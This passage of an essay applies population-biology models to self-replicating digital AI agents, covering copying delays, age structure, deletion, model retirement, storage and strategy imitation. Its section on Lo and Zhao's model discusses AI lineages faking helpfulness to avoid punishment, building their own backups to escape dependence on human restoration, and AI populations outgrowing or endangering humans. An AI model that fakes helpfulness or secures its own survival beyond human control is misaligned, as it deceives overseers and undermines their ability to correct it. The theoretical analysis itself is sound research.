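- **Set-up.** Someone or something has to find a machine, load the weights and connect the tools.
- **Earning.** An agent that pays for its own copies has to save the price of the first one.
- **Access.** The new copy may need its own accounts and passwords, or approval from a person.
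- **Training.** A successor that differs from its parent may need to learn before it can do its job.

A delay before every copy has a different effect from a delay only at the start. If a copy costs a day's income, an agent makes its first after one day and another each day after that. With the same hazard of 0.1, its *r* is 0.59, compared with 0.47 for an agent that waits a day and then copies at random moments, once a day on average. A parent can shorten its copy's wait by giving it money, but must then wait longer to afford another. Because these delays depend on wealth, a model based on age alone will be inaccurate if income varies. A later section covers states other than age.

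A delay that is the same for both types can change which one grows faster. Suppose every new copy needs a day of set-up before its life begins. The early agent then copies two days after its parent made it, and the late agent after six. Their growth rates fall to 0.35 and 0.38, so the late type now grows faster. This happens whenever set-up takes longer than about 17 hours, because a fixed delay lengthens a one-day generation by a much larger proportion than a five-day one. A lengthening queue for machines would have the same effect. Requiring human approval for each copy would also slow both types, but the early type more.

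### Replicator equations with ages

These calculations treat each type's timetable as fixed. If agents also play a game such as Hawk–Dove, their copying rates and hazards change as the mixture of types changes, and an agent's age may affect how well it plays. Argasinski and Broom (2021) combine the two kinds of model in *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations* by adding age structure to the replicator equation.

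They divide each type into age classes. For type *j*, let *aⱼ*(*i*) be the fraction of its agents in age class *i*, *fⱼ*(*i*) the copying rate at that age, and *sⱼ*(*i*) the chance of surviving to the next class. Write f̄ⱼ and s̄ⱼ for the type's averages over its own ages, and f̄ and s̄ for the averages over the whole population. As in their earlier model, only a fraction *c* = 1 − *n*/*K* of copies find a place. The type's population share *xⱼ* follows

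d*xⱼ*/d*t* = *xⱼ*[(f̄ⱼ − f̄)*c* + (s̄ⱼ − s̄)].

The form is the same as in that model, but the averages now depend on how old each type's agents are. A second equation tracks their ages:

d*aⱼ*(*i*)/d*t* = *aⱼ*(*i* − 1)*sⱼ*(*i* − 1) − *aⱼ*(*i*)(f̄ⱼ*c* + s̄ⱼ).

The first term adds the survivors from the class below. The second combines two things that reduce a class's fraction: agents move out of it as they age, and the type as a whole grows. A third equation tracks the total:

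d*n*/d*t* = *n*(f̄*c* + s̄ − 1).

The ages of a type's agents can temporarily raise or lower its share, regardless of its long-run growth rate. Suppose a type has the one-day wait from the table above and consists entirely of new copies. Its numbers will fall by about 10 per cent on the first day, because operators delete some agents and none can copy yet. The type would seem to be dying out that day, although it will eventually grow at 0.47 per day. Argasinski and Broom prove that, without crowding and with constant survival rates, each type's mix of ages stabilises and the Euler–Lotka equation then holds. With crowding, the mix that each type tends towards keeps changing as the population grows.

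Crowding in these equations reduces births but does not affect survival. So if timetables are fixed and no game is involved, the earlier result applies, and the type with the highest lifetime output should win once the population stops growing. A modeller who expects operators to delete running agents would need to put crowding into the survival terms instead.

The paper's worked example is about sex ratios. Three inherited strategies made 5, 55 or 95 per cent of a female's offspring male, and males were less likely to survive than females. The simulated population settled at equal numbers of male and female newborns, as classical theory predicts. The theory also predicts that all strategies then have equal success in births, but in the simulation their success in births differed, and differences in survival made up for this. Argasinski and Broom leave the full explanation to later work.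 Types of digital agent could balance in the same way, even though they have no sexes, and a modeller who recorded only copying would wrongly expect the balance to shift.

The main drawback is size, since ten types with 100 age classes each need about a thousand equations. The age classes must be short enough that payoffs hardly change within each class. A version with continuous age is shorter to write, but Argasinski and Broom point out that it mixes two kinds of differential equation, and that there is no general theory or ready-made software for such mixed systems.

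### A prisoner's dilemma with ages

In *Age structure, replicator equation, and the prisoner's dilemma*, John and Müller (2022) reduce the problem to a single equation by assuming that the game has only a small effect. In their model, two types have different timetables but the same growth rate *r* when they aren't playing. The game raises or lowers each type's copying rate by a small percentage. Each type's mix of ages settles within a few generations, while population shares change much more slowly, so the modeller can treat the mix as already settled.

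*Aᵢ*, the average age at which agents of type *i* make copies in the growing population, is all that remains of the timetable. If a game raises copying at every age by a small fraction *g*, then *r* must rise by Δ*r* to bring the integral in the Euler–Lotka equation back to 1. The extra discount lowers the integral by about *A*Δ*r*, so Δ*r* = *g*/*A*. One per cent more copies therefore adds 0.01 per day to the early type's growth rate but only 0.002 to the late type's, because the early type's gains compound five times as often.

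If *x* is the share of type 1, with each agent weighted by its reproductive value (how much an agent of its age contributes to the future population), the modified replicator equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g*₁/*A*₁ − *g*₂/*A*₂).

John and Müller apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators pay a cost *c* to produce a benefit that everyone shares, so *g*₁ = *bx* − *c* for cooperators and *g*₂ = *bx* for defectors. If both types copy at the same average age, the benefit cancels and the cooperators always decline. If their ages differ, the equation becomes

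d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*bx*(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − *cA*₂]/(*A*₁*A*₂).

A population of cooperators can then resist defectors if *b*(*A*₂ − *A*₁) > *cA*₂, which requires the defectors to copy at a sufficiently older age.

Suppose cooperators make two copies at around one day old and defectors make four at around two days old, so both have an *r* of about 0.69. Let the benefit be 3 per cent and the cost 1 per cent. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators make 2 per cent more copies than they would without the game, which adds 0.02 per day to their growth rate. A rare defector makes 3 per cent more, but because it copies at twice the age, the extra copies add only 0.015 per day. Cooperation is therefore stable, but it spreads only if cooperators already make up more than two thirds of the population. A population of defectors is always stable too.

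Cooperation could start from nothing only under stricter conditions. John and Müller let the amount of cooperation vary continuously and found that small increases don't spread in a population without cooperation if the first bit of cooperation has a real cost. Cooperation can spread from a very low level if that cost is negligible and cooperating also makes agents reproduce considerably younger. They acknowledge that this requires a strong link between cooperation and the age of reproduction.

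It isn't obvious why digital agents would have such a link. Agents that share code might help one another's copies set up faster, but quicker copying would normally also raise their growth rate. Cooperators would then have a direct advantage, as in Tarnita and Traulsen's example of cooperators that grow faster on their own. The age effect would hardly matter.

The result also depends on cooperation increasing everyone's copying by the same percentage. If it instead lowered everyone's hazard by the same amount, both growth rates would rise equally, and cooperation would affect which type wins only through its cost.

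Crowding could also undo the result. John and Müller assume exponential population growth, and they expect that a similar theory for a constant population would have to start from types with equal lifetime output. In the example above, the defectors' lifetime output is twice the cooperators'. If full hardware blocked copying, that difference alone would make the defectors win, and game payoffs of a few per cent would be too small to prevent it.

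### When a modeller can ignore age

If each type has a constant copying rate *b* and a constant hazard μ, a new copy has the same prospects as an agent that has run for a year, so the mix of ages has no effect on growth. The modeller can then put each type's growth rate, *r* = *b* − μ, straight into the replicator equation. Agents that can copy from birth and don't wear out may therefore need a simpler model than animals do.

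John and Müller show that their equation also becomes the standard replicator equation, apart from its speed, when all types share the same timetable, however complicated. This result would suit a comparison between two system prompts on otherwise identical agents, if the prompts only slightly affected copying and survival.

A short wait makes little difference if agents rarely copy. In the example with one copy a day, an hour's wait lowers *r* only from 0.90 to 0.86. If agents make one copy every ten days and have a hazard of 0.01, even a full day's wait lowers *r* from 0.09 to 0.08. The modeller should compare the wait with the usual time between copies, since an hour would be a serious delay for agents that could copy every ten minutes.

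When timetables differ and the waits are long, the modeller can still calculate each type's *r* from the Euler–Lotka equation and use it in the replicator equation, provided conditions change slowly. A sudden shock can make this inaccurate for a while. If an outage prevents all copying for a week, every surviving agent will be at least a week old when copying resumes. All agents of a type with a one-day wait will then be old enough to copy, so the type will at first grow at 0.9 per day, as fast as a type with no wait.

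## Death without a natural lifespan: replacement, storage and shared failure

So far, a single hazard has covered every way of losing an agent. A constant hazard describes random deletion well, but agents can also run out of money, lose their work to a newer version or go into storage, and these risks change over time in different ways. Many agents can also fail at once, which may change which type wins even if each agent's own risk stays the same. In this section, fitness means the growth rate *r*, or its long-run average where shared failures make growth irregular.

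### Four ways to stop running

Deletion destroys the last copy of an agent's files. If operators delete at random, the hazard is the same at every age.

An agent's risk of losing funding depends on its savings. Suppose an agent gains a day's rent with probability 0.55 each day, loses a day's rent otherwise, and shuts down when it has nothing left. Its chance of eventually shutting down is 37 per cent if it starts with five days' rent and 2 per cent if it starts with 20. Agents that survive their first weeks have usually saved something, so this hazard tends to fall with age.

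Replacement occurs when a newer version takes over an agent's work, and the hazard of replacement usually rises as rivals improve. A stored agent, unlike a replaced one, can come back, so a model of storage needs the rates at which operators store and restart agents, and the hazard of losing a stored file.

| Way of stopping | Example rate per month | How the risk changes | Can the agent return? |
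|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1% | Same at every age | No |
| Loss of funding | 2% | Falls as savings grow | Only if someone kept a copy |
| Replacement | 6% | Rises as newer versions appear | Yes, if the developer kept the files |
| Storage | 5% stored, 20% of stored agents restarted, 0.1% of them lost | Depends on demand for hardware | Yes |

The replacement rate comes from the service lives of real models, and the other rates are illustrative. Hazards add, so the first three total 9 per cent a month. If each agent makes 0.15 copies a month and none are stored, the type grows at a rate of 0.06 a month.

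### How long AI models stay in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for Claude models. Ten models whose names include a date retired between July 2025 and August 2026. They lasted 12 to 25 months from that date, with an average of 16, which corresponds to a hazard of about 6 per cent a month. OpenAI plans to shut down its original GPT-5 in December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after 29 months.

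When a company retires a model, the model's work mostly passes to its successor. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how programmers changed their software when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Of the 2,236 changes that named a new model, only 8 per cent switched providers. From December 2026, Google will automatically redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A modeller who treats each company's models as one lineage would record little or no loss in these cases.

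Developers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, whereas the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in line with their number. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access after shutting a model down, but its retirement policy doesn't promise to keep the weights.

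Some AI models have returned or stayed available after being retired. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. The company hasn't promised to do this for every model.

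A promise to store models for as long as a company exists also creates a shared risk. If the company closed and nobody took over its files, all its stored models would disappear together. Publishing the weights would spread that risk across many owners. The Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that some GPT-4o users have asked OpenAI to do this.

### Why selection weakens with age

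In 1966 the biologist William Hamilton used the Euler–Lotka equation to work out how much a small change at one particular age alters a type's growth rate. As before, *A* is the average age at which agents make copies. For a brief change at age *x*, the effects on *r* are proportional to

e^(−*rx*) *l*(*x*)/*A* for extra copying, and

(1/*A*) ∫ₓ^∞ e^(−*ra*) *l*(*a*) *m*(*a*) d*a* for a lower hazard.

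*The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves* explains that late reproduction counts for less because few individuals live long enough and because, in a growing population, late offspring are diluted among many others. Survival late in life also matters less because saving an agent adds only the copies it hasn't already made. *Age, stage and senescence in plants* shows that selection on mortality never strengthens with age and weakens steadily after the age of first reproduction. Selection on fertility weakens steadily with age as long as the population isn't shrinking.

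According to *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, Hamilton thought two earlier biologists, Ronald Fisher and Peter Medawar, had wrongly equated selection on mortality with an individual's reproductive value. Even if an old agent had excellent prospects, improving them would hardly affect a type with very few old agents.

The argument doesn't assume that bodies deteriorate, so it also applies to agents that never wear out. With a constant copying rate *b* and hazard μ, *r* + μ equals *b*, and both effects shrink in proportion to e^(−*bx*). For the earlier agent, which makes one copy a day and has a hazard of 0.1, a fault that stopped all copying after five days would lower *r* only from 0.900 to 0.893. But if crowded hardware blocked nine copies in ten, the population would be steady and the same fault would cut lifetime output by 61 per cent. Selection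 therefore removes late faults much more effectively when copying is slow.

*Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* summarises three main theories of ageing that biologists have built on Hamilton's result. Harmful mutations that act late in life may accumulate. A mutation may also spread because it helps early in life, even if it does damage later. Or the body may put fewer resources into repair in order to reproduce more. The first two have digital counterparts, such as a log that eventually fills the disk, or an agent that works faster at first because it never tidies its notes. The third is less relevant because restoring a file from a backup takes few resources. But a copy that inherits its parent's overfull log starts life with the same problem, so the time it has been running is a poor measure of its age.

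Digital agents fit Hamilton's premise that some individuals will always be lost, but not his premise that the population keeps growing, because growth stops once the hardware is full. If the population shrinks by 3 per cent a day, mainly because operators delete new agents, while established agents disappear at only 1 per cent a day, selection on copying gets stronger with age.

Annette Baudisch found that the decline in the strength of selection with age is inevitable only under restrictive assumptions about how mutations act. For instance, a mutation that halves the risk of death at a given age raises fitness more at a dangerous age than at a safe one, even if the dangerous age comes later.

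### Hydra and negative senescence

*Hydra*, the polyp whose death rate hardly rises with age, continually renews its body from stem cells. An agent restored from a clean file every night is renewed in a similar way, though restoration may erase what it learned that day.

In *The Case for Negative Senescence* (2004), James Vaupel and colleagues argued that death rates can fall with age in species that keep growing as adults, since larger individuals may be safer and more fertile. The agent that saves rent fits this idea, as does one that expands to machines in several countries. *Senescence* explains why selection can remain strong in later life. The strength of selection at a given age or stage depends on the number of individuals there multiplied by their reproductive value. If large agents make most of the copies, their reproductive value can compensate for their small numbers.

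However, the average death rate can fall even when no agent becomes safer. Suppose half of all new agents have a constant hazard of 10 per cent a day and the other half 1 per cent. The average hazard starts at 5.5 per cent and falls to 1.6 per cent after 30 days because most of the agents with the higher hazard have died.

### Obsolescence can look like ageing

Agents that don't deteriorate can still have a hazard that rises with age. Suppose an agent's monthly hazard starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point each time its developer releases a newer version. With a release every three months, the hazard reaches 5 per cent after a year and 9 per cent after two. A table of death rates by age would resemble an ageing animal's, but the hazard would stop rising if releases stopped.

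Real models show a similar pattern. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how often researchers used 62 language models in their published work. Use of a model typically rose, peaked and then fell. It peaked about four years after release for models from 2019, but after 18 months for models from 2023. A model's lifespan, the time for which yearly use stays above half its peak, was 23 per cent shorter with each later release year.

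The method excluded models whose use was still rising, which may exaggerate the trend by leaving out the longest-lived recent ones. But the trend persisted when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models she included. The findings are consistent with displacement by better models but don't prove it.

A modeller can separate ageing from obsolescence by comparing two copies of the same weights, one started yesterday and the other a year ago. The older copy has aged if it does worse than the newer one, and both are obsolete if they do equally badly against newer rivals. Storing a copy on a disk for a year would stop it from ageing but not from becoming obsolete. A forecast that used the age-based table would fail as soon as developers sped up or slowed down their releases.

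### When every copy fails together

Suppose type A doubles each period, but with probability 0.1 a failure instead leaves only 1 per cent of what it affects. Type B grows by half each period, and the same failure leaves it with 75 per cent.

If agents fail independently, about a tenth of a large population fails each period. Type A then multiplies by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.80, and type B by about 1.43, so selection strongly favours A.

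If each failure hits every copy at once, the whole population's gains and losses multiply from period to period, like the wealth of the agent betting on a coin. Over many periods, the typical growth per period is

2^0.9 × 0.01^0.1 = 1.18 for A, and 1.5^0.9 × 0.75^0.1 = 1.40 for B.

After 100 periods with ten failures, one A has become about 12 million agents and one B about 400 trillion. The expected number of As is still larger, but only because As reach enormous populations in a few very lucky histories.

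A short trial could easily fail to show this. There is a 35 per cent chance of no failure in ten periods, in which case A reaches 1,024 agents and B only 58. A single failure would leave about 5 As and 29 Bs.

Spreading agents across providers can reverse the result again. If both types divide their copies equally between two providers that fail independently, and rebalance after each period, the long-run factor rises to 1.68 for A and only 1.41 for B. A second provider protects against power cuts and bankruptcies, but would not protect against a flaw in the weights.

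### What storage costs and protects

Seed banks protect annual plants from losing everything in a single drought. In 1966 the ecologist Dan Cohen analysed how many seeds should germinate each year and how many stay dormant.

His method works for type A on a single provider. Let a fraction *g* of its agents run each period while the rest stay in storage, out of reach of the failure. The long-run growth rate is

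0.9 ln(2*g* + 1 − *g*) + 0.1 ln(0.01*g* + 1 − *g*),

which is highest when *g* is about 0.81. With a fifth of its agents in storage, A multiplies by 1.8 instead of 2 in good periods, but a failure leaves it with 21 per cent instead of 1. Its long-run factor rises from 1.18 to 1.45, enough to beat B.

Storage also costs growth when nothing fails. Let operators store agents at a rate σ, restart them at a rate ρ, and lose stored files at a rate δ. The growth rate satisfies

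*r* = *b* − μ − σ + σρ/(*r* + ρ + δ).

The last term counts agents that return, with a discount for the time they missed. With the monthly rates in the table, *r* is about 0.05, compared with 0.06 without storage. Counting every stored agent as dead would give 0.01, a large underestimate.

Seed banks also slow the loss of old types. In the Wright–Fisher model, two newcomers share a parent with probability 1/*N*. Suppose parents instead come from storage and date back three steps on average. If we trace two lines of descent backwards, each has an ancestor in any given step about a third of the time, so both have one in the same step about a ninth of the time. Chance therefore removes types about nine times more slowly. Selection becomes only about three times slower, because a generation takes three steps instead of one.

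A type can return after its last running copy has stopped. Under the replicator equation, its share of running agents would stay at zero, but an operator can restart it from one intact file. The returning agent will face newer competitors, just as an old seed may germinate in a field that other species have taken over.

### When humans decide which agents to restore

Backups are useful only if someone restores them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask what happens if humans do most of the restoring and prefer agents that have helped them.

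In their model, each AI lineage has an inherited probability *f* that an instance behaves helpfully, which means spending a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans. Otherwise it spends everything on replication. A failure strikes the whole lineage with probability *p* per generation. Humans then restore helpful instances with probability *s* and selfish ones with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage can also restore instances itself, with capacity *h* relative to that of the humans.

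In the simplest case, humans restore only helpful instances and the lineage can't restore any. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is

*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*),

which is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*, or at 1 if *p* exceeds *c*. If failures have a 2 per cent chance and helping costs 10 per cent, selection favours a lineage whose instances help 20 per cent of the time. A completely selfish lineage would end at the first failure, and a completely helpful one would grow too slowly between failures.

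For *s* above one half, the general result is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. At the same *p* and *c*, a lineage that can't restore itself evolves some helpfulness only if humans target accurately more than about 86 per cent of the time. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours no helpfulness once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 20 per cent of the humans'. A general benefit to humanity doesn't count, because if richer humans support all AI lineages equally, the helpful ones gain no advantage. But humans could also reward helpful instances between failures, and selection would favour complete helpfulness if the extra reward covered its cost.

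Several changes can undermine this arrangement. Lineages may invest in their own recovery, and a growing AI population may leave too little of the humans' limited capacity for each agent. Humans may also stop checking which agents were helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone can benefit from other people's checks.

Humans may not survive even if some AI activity is helpful. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity increases human population growth and selfish activity reduces it. If AI's influence can grow without limit, and AI can outgrow humans without human help, the helpful share of AI activity must exceed the harm of selfish activity divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of helpful activity. If the harm and benefit are equally strong, more than half of AI activity must be helpful. The 20 per cent in the example would be enough only if helpful activity did more than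 four times as much good as selfish activity did harm.

When human restoration capacity grows with the human population, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, humans reached safety within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. In the two histories that Lo and Zhao compare, more early failures helped humans because the failures slowed the AI population's growth while human capacity was growing. AI lineages that depend entirely on humans for restoration can't drive the human population to zero in this model, because their own recovery would fail first.

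Humans could also punish selfish behaviour directly, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In one example, humans misjudge 10 per cent of instances, helping reduces offspring by 10 per cent, and faking helpfulness reduces them by 15 per cent. Selection favours real help only if the penalty for apparent selfishness is between about 12 and 56 per cent of offspring. With a larger penalty, selection favours faking, because fakers avoid the punishments that honest helpers sometimes receive by mistake.

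Whether selection favours enough helpfulness for human survival depends almost entirely on quantities that nobody has measured well, so the thresholds aren't forecasts. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from broad illustrative ranges, and selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4 per cent of them. The figure rose to 99.7 per cent when they used more favourable ranges for failures, targeting, costs and the required share.

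The result also depends on instances choosing independently. If all instances of a lineage act alike in each generation, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the same *p* and *c* and perfect targeting, the limit on the lineage's restoration capacity falls from 20 per cent of the humans' capacity to about 0.6 per cent. This could be the more realistic case, since copies of the same weights may well behave alike.

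When people choose which agents to restore, they may pick ones that make them feel good, even if those agents don't benefit them. Before GPT-4o was revived, users wanted it back partly because they were attached to the model, which The Decoder describes as people-pleasing.

Like older theories, the model also assumes that agents live for only one generation. Each AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment, after which each instance is replaced by its offspring. The maximum of *p*/*c* therefore depends on the length of a cycle. If a six-month cycle has a 2 per cent chance of failure, a three-month cycle has about a 1 per cent chance, and with the same *c* the maximum helpful share halves to 10 per cent. An agent that lived through many cycles could also build up its own backups. Its capacity to restore itself would then rise with age and could pass the 20 per cent limit without any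 improvement in technology.

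## Switching strategies while running

A strategy can spread through a population even if no agent reproduces, grows or disappears. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how minnows learn from one another to recognise a predator, so the knowledge can pass between unrelated fish in much less than a generation. Strategies could spread faster still among digital agents, because one agent can load another's instructions in seconds. The Price equation includes such changes in its transmission term, but forecasting them requires a rule for how agents switch.

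In this section, a strategy's fitness is the rate at which its users multiply, counting copies and losses but not converts.

### When an agent reconsiders and what it chooses

A revision protocol specifies when agents reconsider their strategies and how they choose new ones. Sandholm imagines that each agent carries an alarm clock that rings at random moments, *R* times a day on average. When the clock of an agent with strategy *i* rings, the agent switches to strategy *j* with probability *ρᵢⱼ*/*R*, and otherwise carries on as before. Users of *i* therefore switch to *j* at a rate of *ρᵢⱼ* per day. If *xᵢ* is the share of agents that use strategy *i*, and the population is large, then

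d*xᵢ*/d*t* = Σ *xⱼρⱼᵢ* − *xᵢ* Σ *ρᵢⱼ*,

where both sums run over the other strategies. The first sum adds the agents that arrive from other strategies, and the second subtracts those that leave. Sandholm calls this equation the mean dynamic.

The theory assumes that agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally and react to present conditions without forecasting. These assumptions support each other, because reacting to the present works best when everyone else changes slowly. They fit commuters better than they fit digital agents that could check a thousand rivals every minute.

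Protocols also differ in the information they require. An agent might know only its own payoff, its own and one other agent's, or the payoff of every strategy. Few agents would know the population's average payoff unless an operator published it.

### How imitation produces the replicator equation

In the best-known protocol, pairwise proportional imitation, an agent that reconsiders picks another agent at random. It copies the other's strategy only if that strategy pays more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Write *Fᵢ* for the payoff to strategy *i*, and [*z*]₊ for *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise. Then

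*ρᵢⱼ* = *xⱼ*[*Fⱼ* − *Fᵢ*]₊.

*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) gives the case of two strategies. Suppose strategy 1 pays more and has share *x*. Only users of strategy 2 switch. They make up 1 − *x* of the population, they meet a user of strategy 1 with probability *x*, and they then copy it at the rate *F*₁ − *F*₂. So

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*F*₁ − *F*₂).

The average payoff F̄ is *xF*₁ + (1 − *x*)*F*₂, so (1 − *x*)(*F*₁ − *F*₂) equals *F*₁ − F̄. This gives *x*(*F*₁ − F̄), the replicator equation with payoffs in place of growth rates. With more strategies, the net flow from *j* to *i* is *xᵢxⱼ*(*Fᵢ* − *Fⱼ*), whichever has the higher payoff. Summing over all *j* gives *xᵢ*(*Fᵢ* − F̄).

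Of the two types that grew at 0.10 and 0.08 per day, the faster took about 230 days to go from 1 to 50 per cent of the population. Suppose instead that 0.10 and 0.08 are the payoffs to two strategies, and that about once a day each agent reconsiders and copies an agent with a higher payoff, with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs. The better strategy also takes about 230 days to reach 50 per cent, but the population consists of the same agents throughout.

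*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) proves that the match also holds in a very large population when agents don't know average payoffs and compare only their latest results. Sandholm shows that copying whomever they meet, whatever that agent earns, also produces the replicator equation if agents' rate of switching falls linearly as their own payoff rises. A good fit to the replicator equation is therefore weak evidence of how agents choose.

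How fast a strategy spreads is a poor indicator of its benefits. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes a protocol called "imitate the better", in which the size of the payoff difference doesn't matter. If every agent that met one with a higher payoff copied it, the same strategy would reach 50 per cent in under five days instead of 230.

### What happens when everyone updates at midnight

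According to *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, the mean dynamic is accurate only if few agents revise at once. Software often updates on a schedule, so many agents may revise together. In the earlier Hawk–Dove game, Hawks earn more than Doves when they make up less than 40 per cent of the population, and less than Doves when they make up more. Suppose that each midnight every agent picks another at random and copies its strategy if that strategy currently pays more on average. The Hawks' share then goes from 30 per cent to 51, 26, 45, 20, 37, 60 and 36 per cent, and it keeps jumping instead of settling at 40.

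Such jumps can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting share eventually produces a completely different sequence. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves that every two-strategy game in which agents do better by differing from the majority becomes chaotic under some imitative protocol. The first protocols in the proof are rather artificial, but the paper also derives chaotic ones from pairwise proportional imitation. Spreading updates over the day would make the smooth equation more reliable.

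### Strategies that nobody uses

Imitation can't revive a strategy that has no users, because there is nobody to copy. A population of Doves would remain Doves forever, even though a lone Hawk would earn 4 while the Doves earned 2.

Under the best response protocol, an agent that reconsiders switches to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff, even if no agent is using it. If agents reconsider once a day on average, an all-Dove population reaches 40 per cent Hawks in about half a day and stays there. This protocol is more demanding because, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out, an agent has to know every available strategy as well as what the others are doing.

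Noisy choice allows for mistakes. In its most common form, logit choice, an agent picks strategy *i* with probability

e^(*Fᵢ*/η) / Σ e^(*Fⱼ*/η),

where η is the amount of noise. When η is very large, the agent chooses almost at random, and when η is close to zero, it nearly always picks the best strategy. With η = 1 in the Hawk–Dove game, 88 per cent of the first Doves to reconsider become Hawks, and the population settles at 44 per cent Hawks instead of 40. Noise also keeps bad strategies in use. One that always paid 3 points less than its only alternative would still have about 5 per cent of the population.

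| Protocol | What a reconsidering agent looks at | Result from an all-Dove start |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | The strategy and payoff of an agent it meets | No Hawks |
| Comparison from a list | The payoff of one strategy from a full list | 40% Hawks |
| Best response | The payoffs of all strategies | 40% Hawks |
| Logit choice, η = 1 | The payoffs of all strategies, with errors | 44% Hawks |

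If an operator deleted every Hawk, Hawks would never return under pure imitation but would soon return under any of the other three protocols.

The second protocol in the table differs from imitation only in that the agent picks a candidate strategy from a list instead of meeting a user of it. This difference can affect more than whether agents adopt unused strategies. Sandholm shows that in standard rock–paper–scissors, imitation makes the shares of the three strategies cycle endlessly, while the other protocols all bring each share to a third. He also finds that combining imitation with some consideration of unused strategies is enough to stop populations from getting stuck as the Doves do. Agents that browse a public catalogue of strategies may therefore behave quite differently from agents that only watch their neighbours.

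### When a popular strategy kills its users

Agents that switch strategies usually also multiply and die. Let users of a strategy grow at rate *r*₁ and non-users at *r*₂. Suppose a non-user that meets a user adopts the strategy at rate *a*, and a user that meets a non-user drops it at rate *b*. The strategy's share then follows

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (*a* − *b*)].

The first bracket is the difference in fitness and the second is the net rate of conversion. Only their sum affects the share, so a strategy can spread even while it harms its users. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, warns that researchers who study human culture often confuse these two forms of selection.

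Suppose a population starts with 10,000 agents, and those not using a particular strategy make just enough copies to replace their losses. The strategy raises its users' death rate by 0.05 per day, but other agents see its success and switch to it at a net rate of 0.08 per day. It therefore spreads at 0.03 per day and goes from 1 to 50 per cent of the population in ln 99 / 0.03, or about 153 days.

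| Day | Share using the strategy | Users | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 136 | 37.5% | about 1,740 | about 4,650 |
| 153 | 50% | about 1,600 | about 3,200 |
| 306 | 99% | about 5 | about 5 |

The number of users peaks on day 136, when there are no longer enough non-users to convert, but their share of the population keeps rising until hardly any agents are left. If operators replaced every lost agent with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, the total would stay at 10,000 and the share would rise just as before, so operators could detect the problem only from the growing number of replacements.

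Agents might copy a risky strategy because its benefits are easier to see than its risks. For example, an agent that skips backups finishes more jobs per day than its neighbours until a disk fails. Agents also meet only others that are still running, so they don't learn from those that failed because of the strategy.

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* accepts that harmful traits can spread when imitation spreads them faster than selection removes them, but doubts that this explains useless medical treatments, because people would have to prefer remedies that don't work. The same doubt applies to digital agents whose owners can see the whole record. If agents compared results over a year, including those of agents that had disappeared, the strategy of skipping backups would be much less appealing.

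### Telling conversion from survival

In both populations below, the number of agents using the strategy rises from 200 to 240 out of 1,000 in a week, but for different reasons. Every copy starts with its parent's strategy.

| Events in one week | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made by users | 50 | 10 |
| Losses among users | 10 | 30 |
| Copies made by non-users | 10 | 60 |
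| Losses among non-users | 50 | 40 |
| Non-users who adopt the strategy | 0 | 70 |
| Users who drop it | 0 | 10 |

The Price equation separates selection from conversion, which appears in the transmission term. In the first population, the selection term is +4 percentage points and the transmission term is zero. In the second, the selection term is −2 points and the transmission term is +6. In a week, 15 per cent of the second population's users disappear, compared with 5 per cent of its non-users.

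To fill in such a table, an observer has to follow individual agents and record each agent's strategy over time, the parent and starting strategy of each copy, and the strategy each lost agent was using when it disappeared. The observer also has to distinguish lost agents from stored ones.

Even a complete record can mislead, because agents that are running out of money may adopt a risky strategy as a last resort. Its users will disappear more often even if the strategy itself is harmless. Assigning the strategy to agents at random would show whether it causes the disappearances. An operator could also block switching for a while. If the strategy in the earlier example started with 50 per cent of the population, it would fall to 18 per cent after 30 days without conversion.

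### Inherited rules for a changing environment

An agent can also inherit a rule for switching. *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment* recounts that the biophysicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared two such rules in 2005. Under random switching, an organism changes its state at a fixed rate without checking its surroundings. Under responsive switching, it detects a change in its surroundings and reacts, but the sensing machinery is a constant burden.

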